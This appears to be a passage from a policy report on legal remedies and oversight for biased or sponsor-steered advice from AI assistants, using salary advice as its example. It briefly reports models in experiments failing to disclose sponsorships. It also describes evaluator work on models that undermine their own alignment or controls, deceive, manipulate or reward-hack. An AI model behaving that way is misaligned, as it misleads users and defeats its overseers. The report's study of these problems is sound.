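| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Covered if it is manipulative and likely to do significant harm | Rarely relevant | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not covered for a general assistant | Covered for hiring, promotion and similar uses | The provider and national authorities |
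| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not covered | Covered if a tool screens candidates | An independent auditor |

### Deceptive advice under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's article *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions about a product or service. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

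The job site would probably fail this test. Wu and colleagues point out that the FTC objects to rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment. A candidate who believes the salary advice is meant to help her is in much the same position as someone reading such a ranking. Wu and colleagues add that a company can't fix the problem by asking customers to check the details after they have committed to a product. An operator that leaves disclosure to the model takes a risk, since the models in the flight-booking experiments usually did not disclose the sponsorship.

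The law is harder to apply to the unintended gap. The lower figure is not a false statement, so the company would have misled the woman only if it had done something more, such as promising unbiased advice or concealing a gap it knew about. The FTC could instead argue that the practice is unfair, meaning that it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The woman can't see the gap, so she can't avoid it, but the FTC would still have to prove the injury, and the effect of such advice on pay is unknown.

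She could not sue under Section 5 herself, though many states have similar laws that let consumers sue. Her transcript would also prove very little. Wu and colleagues mention a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline eventually had to honor it. That customer could point to the false promise, whereas the woman has only a plausible number. Even a paired test would not show what the company knew, since that would require its internal test results.

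### The FTC's proposal on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed guidance on how Section 5 applies to the way companies shape their models' answers. According to Reed Smith, under the proposal a company that steers an AI system toward objectives its users would not expect is likely to deceive them unless it adequately discloses the steering. The FTC's announcement (2026) focuses on "undisclosed ideological objectives," but the same reasoning would cover a hidden instruction to keep salary requests low.

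The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still listed as a proposal at the end of August, a month after the comment deadline. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* notes that the statement would be guidance and not a binding rule.

The guidance could discourage companies from closing the salary gap if the FTC adopts it. It distinguishes deliberate ideological steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that hallucinations alone would not raise concerns under Section 5. An unintended gap is more like a hallucination than steering, but deliberately correcting it might count as steering.

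The FTC's proposal singles out Colorado's AI law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the FTC argues that the law could push companies to suppress a correct result to avoid unequal outcomes between groups, and that complying with such a law is no defense against a deception claim. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC wrongly treats removing bias as deceiving consumers.

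If a user asks what women in her job earn, raising the figure to match men's would make the answer false. But if she asks what salary to request, the lower number is no more truthful than the higher one, and a company that corrects it isn't suppressing a fact. The FTC's argument is therefore much weaker for advice than for predictions.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the agency can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* also finds little real argument for overriding state law, but calls the theory of deception fairly aggressive.

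### European and New York rules

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited techniques that work below a person's awareness or are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive." The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

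The job site might meet these conditions if its assistant misled candidates about what employers pay and they lost a lot of money as a result. The unintended gap probably would not meet them, because suggesting a lower number without pressure or a false claim is hardly a manipulative technique, even if it changes what the woman asks for. She could complain to a national authority, which has powers to investigate that she lacks.

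The Act's high-risk duties would be more useful for finding an unintended gap, because they include examining data for bias, keeping logs and managing risks. But they apply only to listed uses, which in employment include evaluating job candidates and deciding on promotion or the terms of work. The duties could cover a model that an employer used to evaluate the woman's application, but they would not normally cover the same model when she asked it for advice at home.

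The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment. Her assistant falls outside the list, so the duties would not apply to it on either date.

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, is narrower still. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An assistant that advises a candidate does not screen her, so the law does not require an audit.

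The city's method would work for advice, though. As Alexander and colleagues note, the law requires auditors to report impact ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the overall median, then divides each share by the highest one. Suppose an auditor treated suggested salaries as scores. With equal numbers of men and women, answers that follow bell curves and a gap of d standard deviations, the ratio for women would be

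Φ(−d/2) / Φ(d/2)

where Φ is again the bell-curve function. For the largest gap that Born and colleagues found between men and women, 0.56, about 39% of women's figures and 61% of men's would be above the median, a ratio of 0.64. For the smallest gap, 0.14, the ratio would be 0.89. A federal guideline for hiring, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so one model would raise concern and the other would not. Local Law 144 itself sets no passing mark.

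### Should an assistant owe its user loyalty?

A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, and a US investment adviser has to put clients' interests first and disclose conflicts. Some legal scholars want similar duties for companies that people trust with personal information. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes such an "information fiduciary" as a party that people can reveal sensitive facts to because legal or technical limits prevent those facts from being used against them.

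Under a duty of loyalty, an assistant's operator could not put its own income or a sponsor's payment ahead of the user's interests. It also could not use what the user revealed against her, for example by telling an employer the lowest salary she would accept. If a conflict of interest was unavoidable, the operator would have to disclose it clearly and perhaps get her consent.

The case for such a duty is that users usually can't tell when an assistant is steering them. The operator knows who pays it and can test its own product, so it is better able to prevent the harm.

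Yang and Nyarko offer some evidence that people will confide in an assistant that serves them. In their experiment, pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides privately and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 87% of cases, and participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those in a comparison group. The new proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. But the comparison group had no second round, so part of the benefit may come from reconsidering the deal. The experiment also tested a helpful procedure rather than a legal duty.

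One objection concerns whose interests count when an assistant advises both sides of a deal. Yang and Nyarko's assistant could serve a buyer and a seller at once because neither had to accept a worse deal. But when a job candidate asks how much salary to request and the employer asks the same assistant how little to offer, one's gain may be the other's loss. A law firm would usually have to turn one of them away. An assistant could perhaps serve both by keeping their conversations separate, but only if its operator had no stake in the outcome.

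Yang and Nyarko summarize an argument by Khan and Pozen that a for-profit platform can't reconcile loyalty to its users with its duty to shareholders, and that the fiduciary label might mainly serve to prevent stronger regulation. Tuch replies that fiduciary law often governs people with duties to several parties, and that the objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers. A law firm's owners also want a profit, but that doesn't entitle the firm to betray a client. Tuch's reply addresses the claim that the two duties are incompatible, but not the worry that lawmakers would adopt the label instead of stronger regulation.

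The cost of testing is a weaker objection because paired tests are cheap, but liability could cost much more. An operator that might have to defend millions of conversations in court could refuse to discuss pay, debt or health at all, which would most hurt people who can't afford a human adviser.

Free services that depend on advertising raise the hardest problem. A duty of loyalty could permit labeled ads below an answer and forbid payments that change the answer. But OpenAI also uses the conversation to help choose the ads. A lawyer could not use a client's money worries to sell advertising to lenders. A strict duty might also prohibit using conversations to choose ads, and the company would lose some of the revenue that pays for free access. A looser duty might allow it with the user's consent, which many people would give without reading the terms.

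A duty of loyalty alone would also not cover the unintended salary gap, because no one's interests compete with the woman's. A lawyer who carelessly advised women to settle for less would violate the duty of care, which requires competent work. For an assistant, this duty could mean running paired tests and keeping the results. Such a requirement would add more to existing law than a ban on secret payments, which Section 5 already largely covers.

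### What outside researchers may do

Researchers can usually test a model through its API, but the finished chat product is harder to test. OpenAI's terms have long prohibited automatically extracting output from its services, and a researcher who breaks such a rule could lose the account or be sued for breach of contract. Typing the questions by hand, as Harvey and colleagues did with Amazon's assistant, complies with rules against automation but limits the size of the test.

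Criminal charges for a simple paired test are unlikely in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who created fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination would not violate the main US anti-hacking law merely by breaking the sites' terms. Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites likewise does not justify federal charges on its own.

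A company can still sue an auditor or close their account. The same policy protects good-faith security research, but a salary gap may not count as a security flaw. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their products in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The promise would protect an auditor of everyday advice only if it covered bias as well as security.

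### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even a protected outsider can't read a company's internal test results. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. The company also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

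METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for Anthropic, examines whether AI is speeding up AI research. It does not cover advice to ordinary users. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

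Anthropic has also engaged the consulting company Accenture to test models and their safeguards and to assess alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI could be relevant to commercial assistants, but the published description does not mention biased or sponsored advice.

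OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, each within an agreed scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

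Two of the assignments are specific enough to compare with everyday advice:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
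- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. It will assess how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many AI safety researchers say the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that access within a fixed scope does not meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. This matters for hidden bias because an evaluator with a narrow assignment might have to ignore an unexpected salary gap that one with broad access could investigate.

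So none of these assignments explicitly covers everyday advice. Transluce's comes closest, because a test for manipulation could include an assistant that covertly pushes a sponsor's product. But a review of such tests could easily miss an assistant that gives women lower salary figures, because that involves no manipulation. OpenAI's own name-based fairness test is more relevant, but Transluce's announcement does not mention it. METR's broad access at Anthropic might let it examine salary advice, but its published work gives no sign that it plans to.
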